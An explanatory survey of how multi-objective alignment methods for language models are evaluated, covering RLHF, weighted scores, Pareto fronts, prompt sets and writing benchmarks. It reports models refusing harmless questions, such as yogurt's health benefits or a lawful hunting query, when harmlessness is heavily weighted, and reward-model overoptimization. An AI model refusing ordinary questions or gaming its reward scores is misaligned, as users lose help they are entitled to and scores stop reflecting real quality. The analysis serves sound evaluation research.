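# Evaluating multi-objective alignment methods for open-ended text generation

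## Training a language model for several objectives at once

Alignment is further training that brings a language model's output closer to what people want. Most alignment work combines everything people want into a single score. Multi-objective alignment trains or steers the model towards several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or brevity and faithfulness to a source. It keeps these qualities separate because they often conflict. A more thorough answer is usually longer, and a model that avoids every conceivable risk refuses questions it should answer. An evaluation of such a method has to measure how good the text is on each quality and whether the balance between them matches the one requested.

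*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) calls text generation open-ended when the input leaves considerable freedom in what may come next, as in story writing, and directed when the output is a constrained transformation of the input, as in translation. By this definition, summarization is directed, and goal-oriented dialogue falls somewhere in between. Work on multi-objective alignment applies "open-ended" more loosely, to summaries as well as answers to users' questions. This is somewhat justified, because a long post has many acceptable summaries. These tasks have no answer key, so a person, or a program standing in for a person, has to score each text.

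### Rewards and the penalty for drifting

Scores of this kind already drive the training. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three stages. Developers first train a model to imitate good demonstrations. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and their choices train a reward model, a second model that gives a response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). Its training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the response the person chose, y_l is the one the person rejected, and σ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. In the last stage the language model writes responses of its own, and an optimiser adjusts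 it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities have drifted from π_ref's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. If π is trained hard enough on the reward model's score, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

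*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the best model assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Training therefore reweights the responses the starting model could already produce, and a smaller β reweights them more sharply. A comparison between two methods is unfair if they use different values of β or different starting models, however they treat their objectives. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains directly on the compared pairs. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) describes the starting model as a fixed anchor in DPO too.

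### Several scores for one reply

An objective is a quality that receives its own score. In practice, that quality is whatever the scorer measures, and Lee and colleagues explicitly define each objective by the reward model that scores it. Their humour objective is the output of a classifier that separates humorous from non-humorous text. They report that it gives higher scores to brief, casual replies than to long expository ones, so a rise in "humour" may reflect little more than shorter replies.

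MAESTRO trains a single model to follow weights that the user writes into the prompt. The paper illustrates this with a question from BeaverTails, a safety dataset: "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks, rabbits, elk, bear and others, and calls hunting an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, it gives a similar list, then tells the user to check local laws and get the proper licences and equipment. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

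Lee and colleagues do not report scores for these replies, so the numbers below are invented. Each row begins with a reward vector, which lists a reply's score on each objective.

| Reply | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | R, equal weights | R, 90% harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| List with legal advice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |

The columns headed R show the weighted sum R = Σ w_i r_i, where the preference weights w_i are non-negative and sum to one. Turning a reward vector into one number is called scalarization, and R then replaces r in the RLHF formula. The list with legal advice has the highest R under equal weights, and the refusal has the highest R when harmlessness gets 90% of the weight.

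The effect of each weight depends on the scale of its scorer. If the harmlessness model's scores were ten times as large, equal weights would yield combined scores of 2, 16.5 and 20, and the refusal would win. In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) treat this as a persistent problem because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary, and they normalise the scores within each batch of candidate texts before applying the weights.

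Some comparisons need no weights. One result Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of results that no available result dominates. All three invented replies lie on it, but a fourth reply with scores of 2 and 2 would not, because the list with legal advice scores higher on both objectives.

A weighted sum can miss results that are on the front. If the list with legal advice had scored only 1.5 and 1.5, neither of the other replies would dominate it, yet no weights would select it, because one of those two always has a weighted score of at least 2. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that random mixtures can match or beat such missed results. For example, a coin toss between the plain list and the refusal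 averages 2 and 2. They add that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine. The same caution applies to language models, because the points on a published front are averages over many test prompts. A point halfway along may come from a model that gives measured answers, or from one that refuses half the questions and answers the rest bluntly.

### One compromise or a dial

If the right weights on the objectives are known in advance and not expected to change, a single model with a good compromise between them is enough. Serving users with different priorities requires a steerable model, or a set of models, that can produce different trade-offs on request. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) made this distinction for reinforcement learning in general, calling the two cases known and unknown weights.

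The tests for fixed and steerable models also differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose that a benchmark for fixed models should report each objective separately and rank first every model that no other model dominates. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to state the function that combines the scores. The test for steerable models uses a set F of such functions, for instance weighted sums with different weights. If M_f is the model when a user steers it towards f, then f(M_f) should be at least as high as f(M_f′) for every other f′ in F, and the sum of f(M_f) over F can serve as an overall score.

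Neither condition detects a model that ignores its preference setting. Such a model satisfies the inequality because both sides are equal, and if its one compromise is strong, its sum can exceed that of a weaker model that responds to every request. This is a practical concern because in the experiments of *MATO* (2026), methods trained for the trade-off gave smooth, well-spread fronts but lower overall scores, while methods that only described the user's preferences in the prompt scored well but steered badly. Ranking the methods by overall quality would have put a different one first than ranking them by steering. Ready-made tests were slow to appear, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found no existing steerable benchmark, so it adapted two datasets that people had annotated for other purposes.

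Whether adjustable weights are useful depends on the objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez count how often two objectives favour different responses to the same prompt. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness disagree on 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and concision disagree on 77.4% of pairs, and changing the weights improved one but worsened the other. The disagreement rate did not predict the results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Its objectives disagree on fewer than 20% of pairs, yet no trained model improved two at once, apparently in large part because long, repetitive output distorted the reward-model scores.

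The weighted sum also faces an objection of principle, which Sorensen and colleagues concede. Many philosophers hold that some values are incommensurable, so no amount of one makes up for a loss of another. Anyone who accepts that view has to reject the weighted sum and every benchmark built on it.

### How the methods differ

The most direct approach trains a separate model for each setting of the weights. The RLHF version, which Lee and colleagues call MORLHF, took them eleven runs and about 102 GPU hours to cover eleven settings, compared with about 9 GPU hours for their own single model. A multi-objective form of DPO (MODPO) avoids reinforcement learning but still produces one model per setting.

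Merging methods, of which rewarded soups is the best known, train one specialist model per objective and average the specialists' parameters in proportion to the objectives' weights. This saves many training runs, but the merged models are never optimised directly. When Tsoi and Dönmez merged pairs of MODPO models with neighbouring objective weights, the results did not consistently match a model trained directly at the weight in between.

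Decoding-time methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and adjust how it chooses each token. Some mix the next-token probabilities of several specialist models. Others steer one frozen model with a separate reward model for each objective, weighted as the user chooses, as in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026). Decoding-time guidance can also be combined with training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that training substantially improved subjective objectives such as helpfulness and honesty, whereas gains in mathematical accuracy came mostly from guidance at decoding time.

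Another family of methods puts the desired balance between objectives in the prompt. MAESTRO's prompts open with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training rewards the model for following it. Rewards-in-Context, an earlier method, uses target scores instead of weights, so users have to know the range of each reward model's scores.

Adaptive weighting changes the weights during training according to how each objective is progressing. Paunova gives the example of Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on a harm score and raises the penalty on harm whenever the model exceeds the limit. Adaptive weighting usually produces one model with a single compromise between the objectives. MAESTRO also adapts during training, but it changes how often the model trains on each setting of the weights, favouring the settings where it performs worst. The user still chooses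 the weights after training.

### Scoring the three replies

Fair scores for the three hunting replies depend on what counts as helpful. MAESTRO's instructions describe a helpful response as thorough and rich in facts, and by that standard the plain list, which goes on to elk, moose and bear, may well be the most helpful. But a person who means to go hunting needs a licence. If the legal advice counts as help, the reply that contains it is better on both objectives and dominates the plain list, so there is no reason to choose the setting that produced the list.

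Lee and colleagues call refusal the correct response on BeaverTails because its prompts are harmful, but that is hard to accept for a question about a pastime that is lawful in many places. On HH-RLHF, another dialogue dataset, they found that models refused to name the health benefits of yogurt when harmlessness carried most of the weight. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but a held-out scorer not used in training gave them lower ones. Refusing may be a fair response to a user who asks for 100% harmlessness and 0% helpfulness, but it is still unclear whether the scale measures harmlessness or only reluctance to answer.

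The same difficulty arises at different points with other instruments. A win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's response to another's, would show that the legal advice beat the refusal but not on which objective. The judge may be a person or a language-model judge, which is a model prompted to score responses or choose the better of two. A rubric is a list of criteria, and the judge scores a response on each one. An item such as "mentions licences" would separate the two lists if somebody had thought to include it.

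Every evaluation of these methods requires choosing prompts, scorers, a summary measure and baselines. A model that refuses readily may score well on dangerous questions but poorly on harmless ones, such as questions about yogurt. The reward model used in training and a held-out scorer can rate the same refusal differently. The summary measure can change the ranking of methods even when the texts and scores stay the same. On summarization, MAESTRO ranks first by hypervolume, which measures the region of score space that a set of results dominates, but third by average weighted score at the requested weights. Lee and colleagues compare MAESTRO with five other multi-objective methods but not with a model trained on a single overall preference score, so their results don't show whether separating the objectives was worthwhile.

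## Prompt sets with a separate score for each objective

The hunting question comes from BeaverTails, one of a handful of prompt sets researchers use to test most multi-objective methods. Such a test also needs a scorer for each objective, which often comes from a different source than the prompts. The same prompts can produce a sharp trade-off under one pair of scorers and almost none under another.

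### The usual sets and their scorers

Each item in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains two versions of a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, and records which one a person chose. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, report 160,800 training items and 8,552 test items. One part of the dataset records choices about helpfulness and another records choices about harmlessness, so people did not judge each item on both. Researchers therefore train a separate reward model on each part, and use the two models to score any reply on both qualities. Lee and colleagues use a pair built on GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, and add their humour classifier for a third objective.

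BeaverTails collects questions under 14 categories of harm. Lee and colleagues train on about 30,000 of its items and test on 3,000. The closely related PKU-SafeRLHF has an advantage over HH-RLHF because annotators ranked each pair of replies separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Fu and colleagues report 26,874 training items for a set they call SafeRLHF, citing the BeaverTails paper, while Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, use about 26,900 items they call a BeaverTails subset. These are probably the same data under different names.

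The papers also use different scorers. Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized reward models on BeaverTails' own rankings, while Lee and colleagues applied the HH-RLHF reward models to BeaverTails replies. The two papers' scores for "harmlessness on BeaverTails" therefore measure different quantities and are not comparable.

Even simple claims about the prompts need checking. Lee and colleagues attribute MAESTRO's wide margin on BeaverTails to its longer prompts, in which the stated weights compete with more text. But Fu and colleagues report that HH-RLHF prompts are on average eight times as long as SafeRLHF prompts, presumably because they include earlier turns of the conversation. If both papers used the same data, the explanation works only if Lee and colleagues shortened the HH-RLHF prompts considerably.

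For summarization, the usual source is Reddit TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries that people have compared. Lee and colleagues use posts of 100 to 1,200 characters and test on 2,000 of them. A GPT-2 reward model trained on the human comparisons scores summary quality. A detector built on BART, another language model, scores faithfulness by penalizing content the post does not support.

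Two more sets include ratings of each reply on several attributes. HelpSteer2, which Nvidia released in 2024, has about 10,000 prompts, each with two replies. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Annotators rated every reply from 0 to 4 on five attributes. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from several public collections, and *Hummer* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives its size as 64,000.

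| Set | Prompts | Size | Objectives | Usual scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with an assistant | 160,800 training, 8,552 test | Helpfulness, harmlessness, often humour | GPT-2 reward models, humour classifier |
| BeaverTails | Questions in 14 harm categories | 30,000 training, 3,000 test | Same as HH-RLHF | Same, or reward models trained on the set |
| Reddit TL;DR | Reddit posts | 2,000 test | Summary quality, faithfulness | GPT-2 reward model, BART detector |
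| HelpSteer2 | Mostly shared ChatGPT conversations | About 10,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | Human ratings |
| UltraFeedback | Several public collections | 64,000 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | GPT-4 ratings |

The ratings in HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback cover only the replies in those datasets. A model under test writes new replies, so the evaluator still has to train a reward model on the ratings or prompt a judge to score them. Evaluators can use the ratings directly to count how often two objectives favour different replies, as Tsoi and Dönmez did to obtain their disagreement rates.

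### Old models and short replies

Lee and colleagues (October 2026) use a fairly typical setup. They start from LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, use GPT-2 models to score helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality, and limit replies to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words. Agnihotri's *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) plots fronts for phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model from 2023, on the assistant and Reddit tasks. Tan and colleagues start from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) covers several model families, but its tasks are again summarization and safety.

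Experiments like these can show which of several methods moves a given pair of scores further when all start from the same model and data, but even this ranking may depend on the model. Lee and colleagues retrained MO-ODPO, an online form of DPO that also takes the weights from the prompt, on LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. The retrained model gave nearly the same replies at every setting of the weights. The original MO-ODPO experiments, which used a larger model and full fine-tuning, had produced a well-spread front. Lee and colleagues sensibly attribute the failure to their own training setup, and suspect that the spread of a front depends mainly on how steerable the starting model already is.

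That suspicion also applies to MAESTRO's own result. When Lee and colleagues put the weights in the starting model's prompt, with no further training, its replies barely changed. A MAESTRO model trained on a different pair of objectives covered a range four to five times as wide. But the starting model is a weak baseline, because it is a small model from 2023 that follows instructions about percentages poorly. We don't know how much the same training would add to a current model, which may respond well to the prompt alone.

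The tests may also be too easy to distinguish a better model from a worse one. Tan and colleagues applied their method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the replies. It scored the two about the same, giving the smaller model 5.83 for helpfulness and 9.29 for harmlessness, and the larger one 5.71 and 9.28. The larger model did score higher on the helpfulness reward model, 1.93 compared with 1.08, but training had directly optimized that score.

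The limit of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, restricts helpfulness more than the other objectives, because it leaves little room for a thorough answer but plenty for a refusal or a joke. Current assistants often write far longer answers, so these tests miss much of the conflict between thoroughness and brevity.

### Whether the objectives conflict

A prompt set tests a trade-off only if improving one objective tends to lower the score on another. If two scores rise together, one model can be best on both, and changing the objectives' weights should have little effect. Lee and colleagues measured this by counting how often two scorers put a pair of replies in the same order, which unrelated scorers would do half the time. The replies came from a model trained on demonstrations but not yet on any reward.

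| Set | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

The scorers clearly conflict on the two assistant sets but are nearly independent on summarization. Lee and colleagues conclude that summarization leaves little trade-off for any method to find. This undercuts MAESTRO's first place there, which was effectively a tie with Bone Soups, a merging method. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 1.478, with a standard deviation of 0.111 over five training runs, and Bone Soups' was 1.470.

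Objectives with independent scores still involve a mild trade-off. Suppose the two scores of a reply follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and correlation ρ, and someone samples many replies and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. Selecting for one objective alone raises it by some amount m and changes the other by ρm. Selecting with equal weights raises each by m√((1 + ρ)/2). At a correlation of −0.65, equal weights raise each objective by only 42% of m, and selecting for one alone lowers the other by 65% of m. At zero, equal weights raise each by 71% of m, and selecting for one alone leaves the other unchanged. At +0.9, equal weights raise each by 97% of m, and the choice of weights hardly matters.

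Two pairs of scorers with nearly the same correlation can leave different amounts of room for trade-offs. In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the summary scorer with a general reward model built on DeBERTa, another older language model. Its agreement with the faithfulness detector was 43.8%, almost the same as the earlier figure. The first pair of scorers had given a short front, but with the new pair MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every setting, so its front shrank to a single point. Even separate models for each setting spread out only slightly.

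The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness can also disappear when the scorer changes. Tan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF, each for a single objective. The reward models gave one model 1.91 for helpfulness and −1.23 for harmlessness, and the other −0.35 and 1.12. This is a steep trade-off, since the gap in harmlessness is well over one and a half times the typical spread between replies. The DeepSeek judge also rated the first model much more helpful, by 5.79 to 3.57, but rated the two almost equally harmless, at 8.47 and 8.71. The first model's average score from the judge was higher than those of three of the four multi-objective methods in the comparison, as one would expect if the objectives barely conflict. Whichever scorer deserves more trust, a claim that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on HH-RLHF is incomplete without the names of the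 scorers.

### Sampling many replies to one prompt

A more direct check is to sample many replies from the starting model for each prompt, score each reply on both objectives, and compute the correlation between the two scores within that prompt. The evaluator then finds the best attainable pairs of scores, meaning those of replies that no other reply dominates. This step matters because training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring replies, whereas the correlation depends on all of them.

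The two prompts below are invented to show how the results can differ. A and B are the two objectives.

| | Scores (A, B) of the sampled replies | Correlation | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 2), (6, 1), (6, 6) | −0.53 | (6, 6) |
| Prompt 2 | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4) | 0.74 | (4, 6) and (6, 4) |

On prompt 1, the two scores are clearly negatively correlated, but one reply is at least as good as all the others on both objectives, so it should satisfy both a user who wants A and a user who wants B. On prompt 2, the scores mostly rise together because bad replies score low on both objectives, and the objectives conflict only among the best replies.

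The same sample can predict what training would achieve. Since the ideal RLHF model reweights replies by exp(R/β), where R is the weighted score, the predicted average on objective m is

Σ r_m(y_i) · exp(R_i/β) / Σ exp(R_i/β)

with both sums over the sampled replies. With β = 1 and all the weight on A, the prediction for prompt 1 is 5.65 on A and 3.29 on B. Equal weights give 5.18 on each, so the user gives up 0.47 on A and gains 1.89 on B. On prompt 2 the same change takes the scores from 5.41 and 4.12 to 4.67 on each, a loss of 0.74 for a gain of 0.55. Repeating the calculation at other weights gives an estimated front before anyone trains a model. The estimate becomes unreliable when β is small, because a few replies then carry almost all the weight, and it cannot account for good replies that are too rare to turn up in the sample. The highest scores in a large sample also owe something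 to scorer error, so a second scorer should confirm them.

Pooling replies from many prompts can give a badly wrong answer about whether two objectives conflict. Suppose three replies to the yogurt question score (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3) for harmlessness and helpfulness, while three replies to a dangerous question score (0, 4), (1, 5) and (2, 6). Within each question the two scores rise together perfectly, and one reply is best on both. Across all six replies, however, the correlation is −0.54, entirely because of the difference between the questions, which a model cannot change. Pooling can also hide a conflict. If easy posts receive high scores for both summary quality and faithfulness, and difficult posts receive low ones, the pooled correlation may be positive even though every post forces a choice between the two.

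Reward models train on pairs of replies to the same prompt, so the comparisons do not determine how scores for one prompt should relate to scores for another. Each prompt's scores can therefore be offset by a different arbitrary amount, and a pooled correlation may partly reflect these offsets. Subtracting each prompt's mean score on each objective before pooling removes them.

Published studies rarely take this precaution. Fu and colleagues report a single correlation for each dataset, −0.51 on HH-RLHF and −0.61 on SafeRLHF, for replies by the small model Phi-2. The agreement rates of Lee and colleagues have a similar weakness, since their description does not restrict the comparisons to replies to the same prompt. Individual posts could still involve a conflict despite the near-zero figure for summarization. The collapse with the second summary scorer is better evidence that little conflict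 exists, at least for that scorer, because two training methods used to search for a trade-off produced almost none.

### Datasets designed around conflict

Wu and colleagues tried to remove conflict from the training data. They first defined a measure of it, Alignment Dimension Conflict (ADC). A reward model trains on a whole dataset with n objectives, and u_s is how often it picks the preferred reply on objective s. Separate copies then train further on one objective i each, which gives new accuracies ū_i,s. The measure counts only the losses:

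ADC = average over i of [ Σ_{s≠i} min(ū_i,s − u_s, 0)² / (n − 1) ]

HH-RLHF scores 85.0, UltraFeedback 67.2, and Hummer, the dataset the paper introduces, 11.0. Hummer's score is six to eight times lower than the others, slightly less than the eight- to tenfold improvement the paper claims. If the scores are in squared percentage points, as the formula implies, further training on one objective typically lowers accuracy on the others by about nine points with HH-RLHF, eight with UltraFeedback and three with Hummer.

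To build the Hummer dataset, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 400 pairs of replies from UltraFeedback and name the quality behind each preference. GPT-4 then condensed the resulting 37 qualities to six, chosen to conflict as little as possible: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. It scored the replies in UltraFeedback on all six, and each pair was assigned to the quality on which its two replies' scores differed most. The final dataset has 46,000 pairs.

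This procedure hides some conflicts without resolving them. If one reply is much deeper and the other somewhat more concise, the pair counts only as an example of depth, and the other reply's advantage in concision is lost. Depth and concision probably still compete. Tsoi and Dönmez's figures for UltraFeedback also point to a gap between ADC and real trade-offs, because the dataset's objectives seldom favour different replies, yet its ADC is high. ADC measures how much a reward model loses on other objectives when it specializes, not whether one reply can satisfy several objectives.

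Separating the objectives has some practical benefit. After further training on helpfulness, the share of attack prompts on which the HH-RLHF reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one rose by 6.2 percentage points. The largest such rise for Hummer was 3.6 points. For testing trade-offs, however, Hummer is most useful as a control. If its objectives do compete less, a method for managing conflict should have a smaller advantage on Hummer than on other datasets, and an equally large advantage would suggest that the method simply trains better.

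*Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (Naseem, Kashyap et al., 2026) introduces MisAlignTrade, a dataset meant to expose conflicts between safety, human values and cultural norms. It contains 382,424 items in 112 domains, 14 of which come from BeaverTails. Small open models generated the replies, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model labeled each reply pass or fail on safety, values and culture. The dataset keeps only prompts with a reply that passed all three checks and another that failed at least one.

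That rule removes the prompts a study of trade-offs needs most, those for which no reply can satisfy all three requirements. Every remaining prompt has a reply that the scorer accepts on all three, so a model that fails on such a prompt has made an avoidable mistake. Yes-or-no scores also cannot show how much safety a model loses for a small gain in another quality.

The reported results are hard to interpret for another reason. Naseem and colleagues define coverage as the share of misaligned items on which the automatic scorer rejects the tested model's own reply, and they treat higher coverage as better. Taken literally, this means a model whose replies were all rejected would score 100%. A second measure, the rate of rejected replies on aligned items, would penalize that model, but even with both measures it is unclear what the headline finding of "12%–34% misalignment trade-offs" means.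 Human annotators checked the classification of misalignment type on 300 items, but not the verdicts on safety, values and culture.

### Choosing a suitable set

A suitable prompt set should have a score for every reply on every objective, preferably from people. PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2 meet this condition for the replies they contain, but HH-RLHF does not. The evaluator should then check for conflict between objectives within each prompt and report the share of prompts where choosing among the best replies means giving up some of one objective to gain on another. The conflict should also appear under scorers that were not used in training, because a conflict that appears only under the training reward models is a poor basis for a test.

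Prompts without a conflict are still worth including if the evaluation reports their results separately. A good model should give much the same answer to the yogurt question at any reasonable setting of the weights. If a model refuses to answer it, an average over the whole set can hide that refusal when scores on dangerous questions improve.

The reply limit has to be long enough for the best answer on each objective, and at least one starting model should be recent enough to follow the weights when they appear only in its prompt. Among existing labels, HelpSteer's human ratings for helpfulness and concision look the most promising because they often favour different replies. However, they don't cover safety, and the concision ratings are useful only if the reply limit allows the model to be long-winded.

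## General instruction and writing benchmarks

The prompt sets in the previous section test two or three objectives at a time. Researchers who train on more rewards tend to report results on broad public benchmarks instead. In *SPARD*, Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use adaptive weighting to train models on eight scores from a language-model judge: correctness, relevance, detail, fluency, logic, instruction-following, structure and tone. They then test the models on seven benchmarks, none of which reports these eight qualities separately. Training helped on most of the benchmarks, but the results don't show whether, for example, tone improved at the expense of correctness. The paper plots all eight scores during training, but they come from the same judge that supplied the rewards.

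The table describes eight benchmarks that papers of this kind report. It lists the usual judge for each, though many papers substitute another.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Usual judge | Reference | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo's answers | Win rate, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 500 hard requests, 250 creative ones | GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 | Another model's answers | Win rate |
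| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Model answers for maths, reasoning and coding only | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 32 writing prompts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None for the rubric score | Rubric score |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 45 scenarios, mostly multi-turn role-play | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None for the rubric score | Rubric score |
| WritingBench | 1,000 writing requests | A fine-tuned 7B critic | None | Overall score, plus style, format and length |
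| LongBench-Write | 120 requests with a stated length | GPT-4o | None | Length score and quality score |
| HealthBench | 5,000 health conversations | GPT-4.1 | Physicians' criteria | Overall score, with criteria underneath |

WritingBench and LongBench-Write report separate scores for some objectives. HealthBench scores each conversation on a list of criteria, which an evaluator can regroup into objectives. The other five benchmarks usually give one overall score per model.

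### One overall number

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge chooses the better of two answers to an instruction, one from the tested model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark corrects the win rate for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. Zhi and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard win rates and human preference rankings, which is good evidence that the win rates reflect which models people prefer overall.

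A single win rate cannot show that a model has improved the trade-off between objectives. Suppose the judge prefers the tested model's answer with probability σ(0.8a + 0.2b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are the model's advantages over the reference in style and constraint-following. A model equal to the reference wins 50% of the time. If training raises its style by 1 and lowers its constraint-following by 1, it wins about 65% of the time, but only because it has shifted towards what the judge favours. It would have the same win rate if training had instead improved both objectives, raising style by 0.5 and constraint-following by 1.

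Steerable models pose a further problem because the judge's implicit weights stay the same when the user's weights change. If the judge favors detail and the user asks for brevity, a model that follows the user's request will lose comparisons.

Asking for a separate verdict on each objective would help. In the invented example, a judge considering only style would prefer the first model to the reference 73% of the time and the second model 62% of the time. A judge considering only constraint-following would prefer them to the reference 27% and 73% of the time, respectively.

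Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, report win rates on seven criteria for a benchmark they built to test research reports. Two judges compare each report with a stored one. Reinforcement learning on a single judge score raised a fine-tuned model's mean win rate from 16.7% to 25.2%, but its win rate for clarity fell from 14.1% to 11.8%, so the mean seems to have hidden a trade-off.

This evidence is weak, however, because the win rates cover only valid answers. Out of 100 requests, the fine-tuned model produced 32 valid answers and the further-trained model produced 17. On clarity, the fine-tuned model won about 4.5 of its 32 comparisons, averaged over the two judges, and the further-trained model won about two of its 17. If failures counted as losses, the mean win rate would have fallen from about 5.3% to 4.3%. Per-criterion scores are useful only if both models answer the same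 requests.

MT-Bench has 80 questions across eight areas, and each question has a follow-up that tests whether the model keeps track of the conversation. A judge model grades replies from 1 to 10 without comparing them to another model's. Each grade combines helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, so it can stay the same when a reply becomes more helpful but less accurate.

Creative Writing v3 tests short literary writing on qualities such as narrative flow and emotional depth. EQ-Bench 3 tests empathy and social reasoning, mostly through role-play. Both use rubrics, so the judge produces more information than the published score. An evaluator who keeps the individual rubric scores could, for instance, compare warmth with frankness.

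Creative Writing v3 has only 32 prompts, which limits the comparison between SPARD and training with equal, fixed weights. SPARD scored 1.60 points higher when both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.79 points higher when both started from Qwen3-8B. If the difference between two models varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average difference would be 1.8 points. Zhi and colleagues report no error estimates for these scores, so either advantage could easily come from the choice of prompts.

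### Scores that separate objectives

WritingBench covers six domains: academic and engineering work, finance and business, politics and law, literature and art, education, and advertising. Each request has its own criteria, and a language model fine-tuned as a critic scores the reply on each one. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic agrees with human judgements more than 80% of the time.

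Papers that use WritingBench often report two easily confused scores for each requirement. For format, the first score averages all the criteria over requests that specify a format, and the second averages only the criteria about format. Only the second measures how well a model handles formatting, because the first also includes criteria about content.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on LongWriter, a collection of long responses, and also tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. One used a judge's overall score as the reward. The other, ACE-RL, gave half the reward for meeting a checklist of constraints and half for staying close to the requested length. Each of the style, format and length columns below covers only the criteria about that requirement.

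| Training | Average | Style | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 58.35 | 66.79 | 52.73 |
| LongWriter fine-tuning | 56.31 | 59.34 | 63.60 | 53.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall score | 70.34 | 74.59 | 79.25 | 70.34 |
| ACE-RL | 77.52 | 79.86 | 86.06 | 77.00 |

Fine-tuning raised the average by 2.24 points but lowered the format score by 3.19. The other format score, which includes all criteria, rose from 54.62 to 56.88, so even a reader checking for a result on format could have missed the loss. If one in five of the criteria behind that second score concerned format, the rest must have risen by about 3.6 points.

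The problem was not visible in the win rate. On Arena-Write, which compares a model's replies to 100 user requests with answers from six other models, fine-tuning raised the same model's win rate from 7.98% to 30.34%. The pattern was milder for the 7B model, whose win rate rose from 15.55% to 41.93% while its format score fell from 70.20 to 69.13. The 1.5B model's format score rose along with all its other scores, so fine-tuning doesn't always lower the format score.

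Both forms of reinforcement learning improved all three scores by a wide margin, and ACE-RL Pareto-dominates every other row. WritingBench can therefore reveal a trade-off, but a weak starting model may have so much room for improvement that no trade-off appears. The scores of stronger models suggest a small conflict at most. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) train two writing models. The 8B model scores higher than the 4B model overall (0.871 to 0.863) and on style (0.90 to 0.88), but slightly lower on format (0.91 to 0.92) and length (0.85 to 0.86).

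Evaluators who want other objectives can label each criterion themselves, for example as "content" or "tone", and average the critic's scores within each label. They should compare two objectives only on requests that have criteria for both, because pooling different prompts can create false conflicts.

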